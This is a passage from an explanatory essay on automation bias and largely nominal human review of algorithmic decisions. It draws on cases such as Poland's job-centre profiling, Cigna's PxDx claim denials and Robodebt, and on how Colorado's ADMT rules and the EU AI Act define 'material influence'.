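According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey linked stronger bias to systems that don't show their confidence in each case. An overall accuracy figure is no substitute, and it may have made matters worse in the heart-sound study. Showing confidence case by case helps only if it is lower when the system is wrong, which may not be true of a failing system. Bias also tends to be stronger when software recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. The bank could therefore show the risk factors without the word "refuse", although officers would then have more work and might lose some of the benefit of good recommendations.

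#### Training and experience

The case for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. Practice alone does not eliminate complacency, and experience gave only partial protection in the mammography experiment. In one of Mosier's studies, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of automation bias, as *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses, but an officer who knows about the bias still has to work out which of the day's sixty recommendations is wrong.

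#### Deciding first

Several earlier studies found that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to commit to an answer before seeing it, and the veterinary radiologists who committed first were less influenced by their tool. The heart-sound study did not find this benefit. This may be because deciding first addresses only one of the causes of overreliance. It makes a reviewer think about the case, which helps if he would otherwise have copied the output to save effort, but it gives him no reason to keep his answer if he believes that the system is usually right and he is not.

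#### Prompts and warnings

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two kinds of deliberate friction. "Reflection machines" prompt users to think critically about a decision, and "defeaters" warn them that a particular output may be unreliable, so that they have to look at other evidence. A defeater could work well in the loan case, for instance by warning that the payment record is three years old. But reviewers may learn to assume that an output without a warning is reliable, and the bank would then replace some commission errors with omission errors.

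### What is wrong with deferring to a machine?

Following a reliable system is often sensible, so philosophers have to explain why automation bias is a fault and not just bad luck. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which the reviewer never looks at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the reviewer looks at it and follows the output anyway. They treat the weak form as negligence, because the reviewer owed the person affected more care. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) examines individual responsibility for war crimes.

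The strong form is harder to condemn. An officer who lacks confidence in his own view and knows that the model has a good record may reasonably conclude that the model is more likely to be right. The objection is that his deference is then rational, so "bias" is the wrong word. The table of disagreements supports this objection, since with a 99 per cent accurate model he would be right to give way in 96 of every 100 disagreements.

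Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's capabilities warrant, however unsure the person feels. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that a small-business applicant is probably creditworthy, but an AI system rates her high-risk. He knows that the system's training data contain too few people with irregular income like hers, but he follows the rating because the system has generally served him well. They say that if the decision turns out to be wrong, it was biased, because he had a good reason to trust the system less in this case.

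The example is persuasive because the officer knew the data had a gap and ignored it. The outcome adds little, since this would have been just as careless if the applicant had gone on to default. That complicates the use of the pathology experiment as evidence of strong bias. The experts adopted contrary advice 67 times, which improved the estimate in 29 cases and worsened it in 38. Without knowing what each expert had reason to believe, an observer can't tell which of those 38 decisions were biased and which were reasonable choices that went wrong.

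Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that strong automation bias interferes with the reviewer's autonomy because it can lead him to act against his own belief. They imagine a radiologist who sees that a lung nodule has irregular edges, knows that the patient smoked heavily, and judges that the nodule is probably not benign, but still discharges the patient because the software classifies it as benign. They concede that this argument fails for someone who is merely unsure, and add two others. First, a person who keeps deferring as evidence of the software's errors accumulates may no longer be exercising the capacity to revise his beliefs. Second, a workplace that treats software as the default authority can weaken people's sense that they are entitled to decide at all.

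Jovchevski and colleagues base their moral argument on the person affected. When that person has an important interest at stake, they argue, a reviewer should be able to justify the decision with reasons about the case, and "the system is usually right" is not enough. They therefore consider an error made through deference more troubling than the same error by a system with openly delegated authority, because the human was there to exercise moral judgement and didn't. Someone concerned mainly with results could answer that the patient is no worse off either way, and that a reviewer who insists on his own judgement may harm more patients than he saves. Jovchevski and colleagues partly accept this, allowing that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify.

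*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) takes a position between the two. It rejects "preemptionism", the view that an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons, and argues that an AI output should count as one reason among others, which is close to the definition of an advisory system. This still permits a great deal of deference. If the officer and the model have the same file and he merely feels differently about it, the model's record may deserve more weight than his feeling. But the model never had the receipt for the phone bill, so its score cannot reflect that evidence, and the officer should be willing to change the result.

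### Testing the level with its reviewer

To establish that a system is advisory, a bank should test it with the people who will use it, and with the screen, time and caseload they will have. Tests of the model alone, or of other people using it, cannot establish this. In the mammography experiment, very experienced readers correctly rated more than twice as many of the wrongly labelled images as inexperienced readers did. Software that is advisory when senior underwriters test it may therefore be influential when new staff use it.

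It should also measure the decision that takes effect. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors classified breast images and separately decided how to manage each patient. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they classified correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. An assessor who looked only at the classifications would have concluded that the trainees had resisted the AI. A bank would make the same mistake if it recorded that officers noticed the receipt but didn't check whether they approved the loan.

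Reviewers' own accounts are a poor substitute for such a test. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, and most participants in the heart-sound study did not notice that the system was failing. An officer who sincerely reports that he checks every file may also be mistaken.

The bank also has to repeat the test as reviewers grow used to the system. Each test must include both wrong recommendations and missing warnings, because an officer who reliably catches a mistaken "refuse" may still overlook a false payslip that the software did not flag.

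## Why human review often leaves outcomes unchanged

An officer with no automation bias may still approve nearly everything the software recommends. His employer decides how long he has for each case, what evidence he sees and what happens to him if he disagrees. These conditions can turn his work into a nominal review, a formal step that rarely changes an outcome, even when the recommendation is wrong.

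### Time and evidence

Suppose a reviewer has to clear 500 cases in an eight-hour day. Even without breaks, she has less than 58 seconds per case. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check 48 cases, and the other 452 will follow the AI system's output. Checking all 500 would take eleven reviewers, so an employer that hires only one has left most of the outcomes to the system, even if it instructs her to review carefully.

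The time a case needs depends on the judgement involved. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that a reviewer needs less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to decide whether the driver is breaking the law. The average time per case can also mislead, because the reviewer could pass 450 obvious cases in 20 seconds each and have more than six minutes for each of the remaining 50. But she would need a way to recognise the obvious cases without relying on the output she was meant to check.

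Extra time doesn't help reviewers who lack the evidence. A loan officer who sees only a score and the word "refuse" can't learn about the phone bill from the screen, however long they study it.

### Job centres in Poland

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The tool added up points for the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor asked the other 16 questions in an interview. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. Those in the third, about a third of the total, had no access to most programmes and no right to appeal the result.

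Counsellors were free to change the profile but did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to ministry figures in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports just under 1 per cent and gives two reasons: staff had little time to consider the results, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

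The working conditions support this explanation. In 2014, there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. That December, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 most interviews took no more than four minutes. Counsellors had nothing more to do if they accepted the profile, but had to type a justification if they changed it. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect these records. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

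It is hard to believe that staff accepted more than 99 per cent of the tool's results because they thought the results were right. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Staff also knew they could override the tool, since 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once.

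However, the override rate understates how much counsellors influenced the results. They asked open questions, kept the list of permitted answers hidden, and ticked whichever entry seemed closest. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor recorded it as "too much competition" or as a lack of job-seeking skills, depending on what she thought the real problem was. Such choices could change the score but did not count as overrides, and the unemployed person could not see or correct them.

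Practice also varied between offices. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer made the final decision in many areas, while elsewhere its result was one part of a broader assessment. The tool was therefore autonomous or influential in some offices and perhaps advisory in others. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same tool, attributes the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and criticises earlier research for focusing on the limits of human thinking. After Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the profiling's legal basis in 2018, the government decided to abolish it by December 2019.

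### The price of disagreeing

The Polish rules made disagreement more expensive than agreement. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a loan officer thinks that a recommendation is wrong with probability *p*. Correcting a mistake is worth *b* to him, writing the justification costs him *c*, and he suffers blame *L* if he overrides the output and turns out to be wrong. If following the output costs him nothing either way, he will override it only when

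*p*·*b* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*L*.

With *b* = 4, *c* = 3 and *L* = 20, he has to be about 96 per cent sure that the output is wrong before he overrides it. If the bank required the same written reasons from officers who agree, the effort of writing would no longer discourage disagreement, and he would override when he was about 83 per cent sure. Most of the remaining caution comes from blame. If he approves a loan against the recommendation and the applicant defaults, the exception is recorded under his name. If he follows a mistaken "refuse", the bank will probably never learn that the applicant would have repaid. If correcting mistakes is worth nothing to him, he will not override however certain he is.

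The numbers are invented, and many people correct mistakes out of conscience. But the model still shows why a bank learns little from knowing that its officers are "free to disagree".

Sometimes the people overseeing a system have no power over how it is used. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise students' grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

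### Targets and missing feedback

When targets reward volume, employees who review carefully can appear to perform poorly. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" system compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and generated debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and targets that favoured the number of notices over their accuracy.

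A target can also measure how closely staff follow a tool's output. The American company naviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, built a tool called nH Predict that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, internal documents show a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a single 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. Under such a target, extending a stay beyond the projection counts against an employee even if the patient needs the extra time.

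Patients suing UnitedHealth over the tool allege that about 90 per cent of its denials were overturned on appeal but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The share of all denials that were wrong may be lower than 90 per cent, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But the company would still hear about very few of its mistakes, and its reviewers would have little reason to think they were making any.

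Removing the target may not be enough, because a reviewer who exercises judgement freely can still leave an unfair outcome in place. The EDPS describes an experiment on hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

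### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check whether a test or treatment matches the patient's diagnosis. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that the system flagged mismatches and company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. This took about 100 hours in total, compared with the 50,000 hours they would have needed to spend ten minutes on each claim.

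Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays and do not keep anyone from getting care.

The documents suggest a financial reason for brief reviews. Former executives said that denying a claim after the usual review by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the PxDx list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Reviewing each claim that way could have cost more than paying it, so the savings depended on doctors spending little time on each denial.

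One patient, himself a physician, challenged Cigna's refusal to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying the patient had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal against a PxDx denial.

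If ProPublica's account is right, PxDx was autonomous for the denied claims, despite the doctors' signatures, because no one judged each claim before the denial took effect. If doctors did examine the claims, as Cigna's response implies, PxDx could have been influential or even advisory, though 1.2 seconds is very little time to examine a claim.

The lawsuit over PxDx, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, has not resolved which account is right. *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (Bloomberg Government) reports that a federal judge in California allowed it to proceed in part on 31 March 2025. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions broke federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether PxDx is an algorithm does not affect its level of authority, because a fixed list can settle a claim as completely as a neural network can.

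By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Both sides proposed a January 2027 deadline for Cigna's reply. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027.

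### Reviewers who do disagree

Reviewers in some public agencies often depart from a system's outputs. The judge in the Dane County bail trial overrode about a quarter of the recommendations shown. In Virginia, judges receive a risk score when they sentence people for certain non-violent crimes. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Judges were also systematically lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk largely because of their age. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence, an aim that the score left out.

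De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline where staff decide which reports of possible mistreatment to investigate. A fault in the hotline's risk-scoring software had caused it to display some incorrect scores. When the score was wrong, staff were less likely to follow the recommendation, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

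The most important difference from the Cigna and Polish cases is probably that judges and hotline staff have independent evidence. Judges can hear from lawyers and defendants, and hotline staff know what the caller said and can consult other records, so a wrong score can conflict with something they already know. Judges also have a secure position and a strong professional sense that the decision is theirs. Hotline staff had less freedom, which suggests that making overrides harder does less damage when reviewers have good evidence of their own. This comparison is only suggestive, because the settings differ in many other ways and no one assigned working conditions at random.

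Reviewers who often override a system do not necessarily improve its decisions. When there are two possible answers, overriding helps only if more than half of the overridden outputs were wrong. If an officer overrides 100 recommendations and 40 of them were wrong, he corrects 40 decisions and introduces 60 errors. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that risk scores used in sentencing reduced reoffending. They attribute this partly to judges' leniency towards young defendants. Whether that leniency was an error depends on whether sentencing should aim only to prevent crime.

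Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but better than the person alone when the person was at least as good as the AI. An organisation that installs a more accurate model may therefore need to check whether its reviewers still improve the decisions.

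### More output for the same reviewers

AI can also overload reviewers by producing more for them to check. In software development, He and colleagues (2026) found that the output of 802 developers doubled while the rates at which changes were merged into the shared code and later reverted (undone) both stayed flat.

Suppose a team used to receive 100 changes a week and accept 80, and now receives 200 and accepts 160. If its reviewers work the same hours as before, each change gets half the attention, yet the acceptance rate is still 80 per cent. If the revert rate is also unchanged, that is some evidence that quality has held up. But the revert rate includes only faults that someone noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change, and the number of reverted changes has still doubled. These figures could come from a team that has become more efficient or from one whose reviewers have stopped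 looking closely.

AI agents make the problem worse when they request permission at every step. If an agent requests approval 200 times in an afternoon and the user spends 30 seconds on each request, reviewing takes 100 minutes. A user who finds this tedious may click "approve" without reading, or authorise whole classes of action in advance if the software allows it. Actions covered by a blanket approval are autonomous, because no one judges them individually. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the user has moved from approver to observer.

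That can be sensible for actions that are easy to undo, and someone who watches the agent's overall progress may catch more serious errors than someone who clicks through 200 prompts. But a log of 200 approvals would overstate how much the user decided.

### Do oversight rules protect faulty systems?

If human review often changes nothing, a rule that requires it may do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight expected of them. It concludes that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

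Suppose a city is considering a tool that wrongly rejects 10 per cent of benefit claims. Officials might refuse to buy it without human review, but think it safe if the vendor promises that a caseworker will check every rejection. If the caseworkers then catch only one mistake in twenty, the error rate falls from 10 to 9.5 per cent, and the city can blame them for the remaining errors.

Green proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of human review works. The public could then examine the proposal and approve or reject it. This puts the burden of proof on the agency before anyone is harmed, though a test before launch could not show how reviewers would behave after a year of routine work.

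The EDPS reaches a similar diagnosis by listing twelve assumptions about automated decisions that are often false.

| Assumption | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | Real conditions vary, as when a self-driving car meets a road without markings |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | It may have no mechanism for doing so |
| Automation does not affect human judgement | Recommendations steer people towards particular conclusions |
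| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | People may accept an output because a system produced it |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences or feel unqualified |
| People and machines work better together | The combination can have the weaknesses of both |
| Reviewers have the tools to override | The controls may be slow, unclear or hard to use |
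| Explanations improve oversight | A clear explanation can create false confidence |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Errors may be subtle, and organisations may test less |
| Reviewers know what to do | They may lack training or clear instructions |
| Reviewers are able to do it | They may be distracted, or have to take over too suddenly |
| Reviewers intend to prevent harm | Targets may reward something else |

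The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites IBM's Watson for Oncology as an example of the limits of human review. The system recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers expected doctors to catch these errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge its recommendations.

The EDPS proposes a presumption of automation for systems whose operators rely heavily on their recommendations. The organisation would treat such a system as autonomous and design its oversight accordingly, so a system classed as influential on the four-word scale would get the safeguards of an autonomous one. It is difficult to decide which operators rely "heavily" on recommendations, and doing so again requires evidence about what reviewers do.

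Wilson and colleagues criticise the use of phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look better than it is, which they call "humanwashing", after "greenwashing". In robotics, they explain, the loop was an actual circuit in which sensors sent information to a controller, the controller sent instructions back to the machine, and a person could take part. A system that makes decisions about loans or benefits usually has no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means informing her without expecting her to act. The phrase can therefore suggest that a person has control when she only receives information.

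They suggest asking what effect the human has on the decision and what evidence supports the claim. Those questions are more useful than banning the phrase, since "human oversight" or "expert review" can be just as empty. But a lack of evidence does not prove that a reviewer has no effect. An organisation may never have measured the effect, in which case the honest label is "unknown".

### The case for keeping reviewers

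Defenders of human review can accept most of this evidence and blame the conditions reviewers worked under. The child-welfare staff resisted wrong scores better than we would expect if people were generally incapable of it, and the outside doctor in the Cigna case corrected the denial after reading the file. The EDPS, following Sterz and colleagues, lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish counsellors had a button for changing the profile, but many lacked the time, guidance and freedom to use it well. On this view, their record reflects how poorly the job centres organised the work and is weak evidence of what review could achieve.

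Review can also be worthwhile when it changes few outcomes. If reviewers correctly change 0.5 per cent of 100,000 decisions, 500 people benefit. When someone is about to lose an income or a hospital bed, even a small chance that a reviewer notices a mistake may justify the expense. A named reviewer also gives the applicant someone to contact, although this helps little if the reviewer has no authority.

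Green would answer that an organisation should have to demonstrate these benefits before relying on them. This seems right, because an organisation can promise review without paying for the time it takes. The two sides disagree less about what good review looks like than about whether organisations will pay for it when the savings from automation depend on reviewing quickly. In the example of 500 cases a day, an employer that can afford only one reviewer could give her just the 48 cases where a mistake would do the most harm. She might then review them properly, but the employer would have to acknowledge that the other 452 decisions are autonomous.

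## Legal tests for how much an output influences a decision

Several laws now make a lender's or employer's duties depend on how much an AI output influences its decisions, but their thresholds are very different. An output may meet Colorado's threshold if it plays more than a trivial part in a decision, while California's requires the software to replace the human decision-maker almost entirely. A bank using the same model and the same officers in both states could therefore have to give a refused applicant an explanation under one law but have no duty to the applicant under the other.

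### Colorado's "materially influence"

Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces a broader AI law from 2024 that never came into force. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It regulates "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. The main duties apply only if the output "materially influences" the decision, which requires two things:

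- The output is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, so it plays more than a negligible part.
- The output affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending, by limiting the options, or by otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

The second limb can be read in two ways. "Affects the outcome" suggests a narrow reading, in which the applicant would have received a different answer without the output. Under the Act, however, a change in how someone makes the decision also counts as an effect on the outcome, which gives a wider reading. Suppose software automatically refuses an applicant who has no income and whom any officer would have refused. The output has no effect on the outcome under the narrow reading, because the answer would have been the same, but it does under the wide reading because it replaced a person's judgement. The law firm Bryan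 Cave Leighton Paisner favours the wide reading in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), but the influence share measures only effects that count under the narrow one.

Before a bank covered by the Act uses such a system, it must tell applicants that it will do so. A prominent public notice to all applicants is enough, so the bank does not have to predict how the officer will treat the output in each case. If the result is adverse, the bank has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The applicant can then correct inaccurate data and ask for human review, which the bank must provide to the extent commercially reasonable.

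#### Tools that summarise, sort and file

The Act excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information "for human review of administrative processing". A separate exclusion covers summaries for human review if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count as material influence. The Act also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so software that flags suspicious insurance claims may fall outside the Act however much authority the software has.

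A screen that shows the past 24 months of an applicant's payments easily fits these exclusions. A model that picks the "five most relevant entries" is harder to classify, because its output presents information but also reflects a judgment about what matters. Draft rules from August 2026 defined "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion generated by the software. A choice of relevant entries arguably qualifies, and a summary that describes someone as having "a poor payment history" almost certainly does. A summary that only omits the applicant's explanation might fall outside the Act, although the omission could harm her just as much.

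### Two draft standards

The Act leaves it to the attorney general to clarify what "materially influence" means. On 11 August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public to choose between two standards.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a factor de minimis | It has only a trifling, trivial or incidental impact on the outcome | It is not a substantial factor in the decision |
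| If other factors mattered more | The output can still count | The output may be de minimis if independent factors played a significantly larger role |
| What to consider | Whether the decision-maker saw the output first, whether the decision matches it, whether they saw the primary evidence, and whether their judgement was independent | Whether they analysed other information, whether the output mattered significantly less, whether the other information fits the outcome, and whether they had the knowledge and authority to decide |
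| Evidence against material influence | A judgement recorded before the output was available, a decision-maker who never saw the output, a decision that differs from it, a documented cut-off on another factor, or other persuasive evidence of independence | Independent analysis of substantial other information, an outcome consistent with it, authority to decide on it, and enough knowledge to understand it |

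Both standards contain the same rebuttable presumption, which the business needs evidence to overcome. The presumption applies when an output limits the options, sets a threshold, or provides a ranking, score, classification, recommendation or other inference. The output must also concern the individual, match the final decision, and either reach the decision-maker or screen the information the decision-maker receives.

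According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's blog, Byte Back (2026), the main difference is how hard the presumption is to rebut. The firm expects businesses to find Standard 2 easier to satisfy.

#### The loan officer under each standard

Suppose the bank in the loan example operates in Colorado. The officer sees 14 per cent and the word "refuse" on the screen, and he refuses the applicant. Under either standard, the presumption applies whether he studied the file for an hour or signed at once.

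The careful officer asked for payslips and for proof that the applicant had paid the phone bill, then refused the loan. The bank has a good case under Standard 2 because he analysed substantial evidence apart from the score, that evidence supported a refusal, and he had the knowledge and authority to approve the loan. Its case is weaker under Standard 1 because he saw the output before he reached a view and his decision matched it. The bank could offer his notes as persuasive evidence that he decided independently. But showing that the payslips mattered more would not help the bank if the score had more than a trivial effect on him.

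The bank also could not rely on its policy of refusing everyone above 10 per cent. Standard 1 accepts a documented cut-off on some other factor, such as a minimum income, but the bank's 10 per cent limit applies to the output itself.

Standard 1 fairly clearly covers the officer with sixty applications to clear. Standard 2 should cover him too, because he did not analyse the file independently. But the bank's records would show a qualified officer with full authority, a credit file on his screen, and an unpaid bill consistent with a refusal. Three of the four kinds of evidence in Standard 2 describe the officer's position or the contents of the file. The fourth, independent analysis, concerns what he did and is the hardest to check afterwards.

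The standards also diverge when an output has a small weight but decides a close case. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* mentions an employer that weights an automated score equally with its interviewers' scores. Imagine that the automated score counts for only 20 per cent, the interviewers' score for 80 per cent, and the pass mark is 65. A candidate who gets 70 from the interviewers and 40 from the software has a total of

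0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64,

so the employer rejects her. With 45 from the software she would have passed. Under Standard 1 the automated score is plainly a factor. Under Standard 2 the employer could argue that it was de minimis, since the interviews carried four times the weight, even though the software's score made the difference for her.

Standard 1 makes influence easier to measure, because a judgement recorded before the output appears also lets an assessor calculate a switch rate. In both of the invented loan offices with a 3 per cent override rate, the final decision matched the output in 970 of 1,000 cases, so the presumption would cover 970 decisions in each. Office B's reviewers had reached all 970 before they saw the output, and the bank could show it. Office A's reviewers had reached only 800 beforehand. In the other 170 cases, the record would count against the bank because it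 would show that the reviewer had switched.

Both drafts leave the meaning of "consistent" unclear. If the officer sees a recommendation to refuse and offers €5,000 instead of the €8,000 the applicant wanted, the recommendation may well have caused the reduction. The bank could still argue that the presumption did not apply because his decision differed from the output.

### From the interim draft to the adopted rules

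The Department's interim draft of 6 October settled on one framework. Its standard is closer to California's but keeps a rebuttable presumption, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) lists the evidence a business could use to rebut that presumption. Much of the list comes from Standard 2, including independent analysis of substantial primary evidence and the expertise and authority to reach a different decision. Other items, such as a consistently applied threshold or an outcome that contradicts the output, resemble Standard 1.

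The interim draft also added two considerations that bear directly on real authority. One is whether internal materials direct staff to treat the output as authoritative. This would reveal instructions like the target for patients' stays reported at naviHealth. The other is whether the software processes data that the decision-maker could not reasonably review or reproduce. For example, a loan officer who can read a credit file still can't check a score that a model derived from thousands of other borrowers' transactions.

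The presumption that a tool influenced a decision applies even when a person also reviews the case. In one of the interim draft's examples, a tool scores employees for promotion, and the manager also interviews every candidate and reads their files. The presumption still applies, as the National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) explains. The interviews and files would matter only if the employer tried to rebut it.

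This was the main point of dispute at the public hearing on 26 October. According to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), participants disagreed about cases where an output and an independent human review reach the same result. Some wanted a standard based on how far the decision-maker relied on the output, while others supported the presumption. The measurements of influence suggest that both sides had a point. Agreement alone cannot show influence, as office B illustrates. But if the applicant had to prove reliance, she would need evidence that only the bank could collect.

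The Department adopted its rules on 19 November. They extend the definition of lending to loan servicing and debt collection, the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes three ways in which an output may materially influence a decision under the adopted rules:

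- The person responsible for the decision reviews the output.
- The business uses the output to filter, organise or narrow the information that the decision-maker considers.
- The business uses the output to make the decision without meaningful human involvement.

The last of these matters because the August presumption described outputs that reach a decision-maker or screen what reaches one. A refusal that software emails to the applicant does neither, although it would presumably meet the Act's own definition. The second covers a recruiter who reads only the top of a ranked list. It is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for tools that merely organise information. A list of applications in order of arrival seems to fall within that exclusion, but a list in order of predicted performance does not.

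Colorado may not be able to enforce any of this on 1 January, because the AI company xAI has challenged the Act in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask the court to block the Act. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

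### The AI Act's exception for minor tasks

The EU's AI Act uses almost the same words as Colorado's law but asks a different question. Annex III of the Act lists uses that are normally high-risk, including the assessment of people's creditworthiness and the selection of job applicants. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the system's intended purpose meets any one of four conditions. The bank could use AI tools that fit each of them:

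| Condition in Article 6(3) | Possible use at the bank |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Turning scanned payslips into a table |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Polishing the wording of a letter the officer has already written |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Flagging that the officer refused someone he would normally approve |
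| A task that prepares for an assessment | Translating, indexing or searching the documents in a file |

Under the Act's recitals, which explain its articles, a system has no material influence if it does not affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision. Read literally, this test is hard to meet. A search tool that misses the receipt for the phone bill affects the substance of the decision, even though searching a file looks like a preparatory task.

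The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 favour a narrow reading of the exemption and address systems that work in combination. In the loan case, one tool could extract the payments from a bank statement, another could sort them into categories, and a third could mark the unusual ones. A supplier might describe each as a procedural or preparatory task, although together they would make most of the assessment of whether the applicant can repay. Assessing the tools separately would reward the supplier for dividing the product.

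Article 6(3) also excludes most scoring systems from the exemption, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability, behaviour or performance at work. The bank's model profiles an applicant by estimating how likely she is to default, so the exemption does not cover it, however carefully the officer considers its score. The definition could also cover a tool that compares the officer's decisions with his past ones, if it evaluates his performance.

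The bank's scoring model is therefore high-risk whether it is advisory or influential, because systems are classified by intended purpose. The provider has to assess and document the classification before it sells the system, and so before any officer has used it. This approach gives the provider a clear answer and prevents a bank from escaping the high-risk rules by adding an officer's signature. However, it makes no allowance for a bank whose officers exercise real judgement.

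### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

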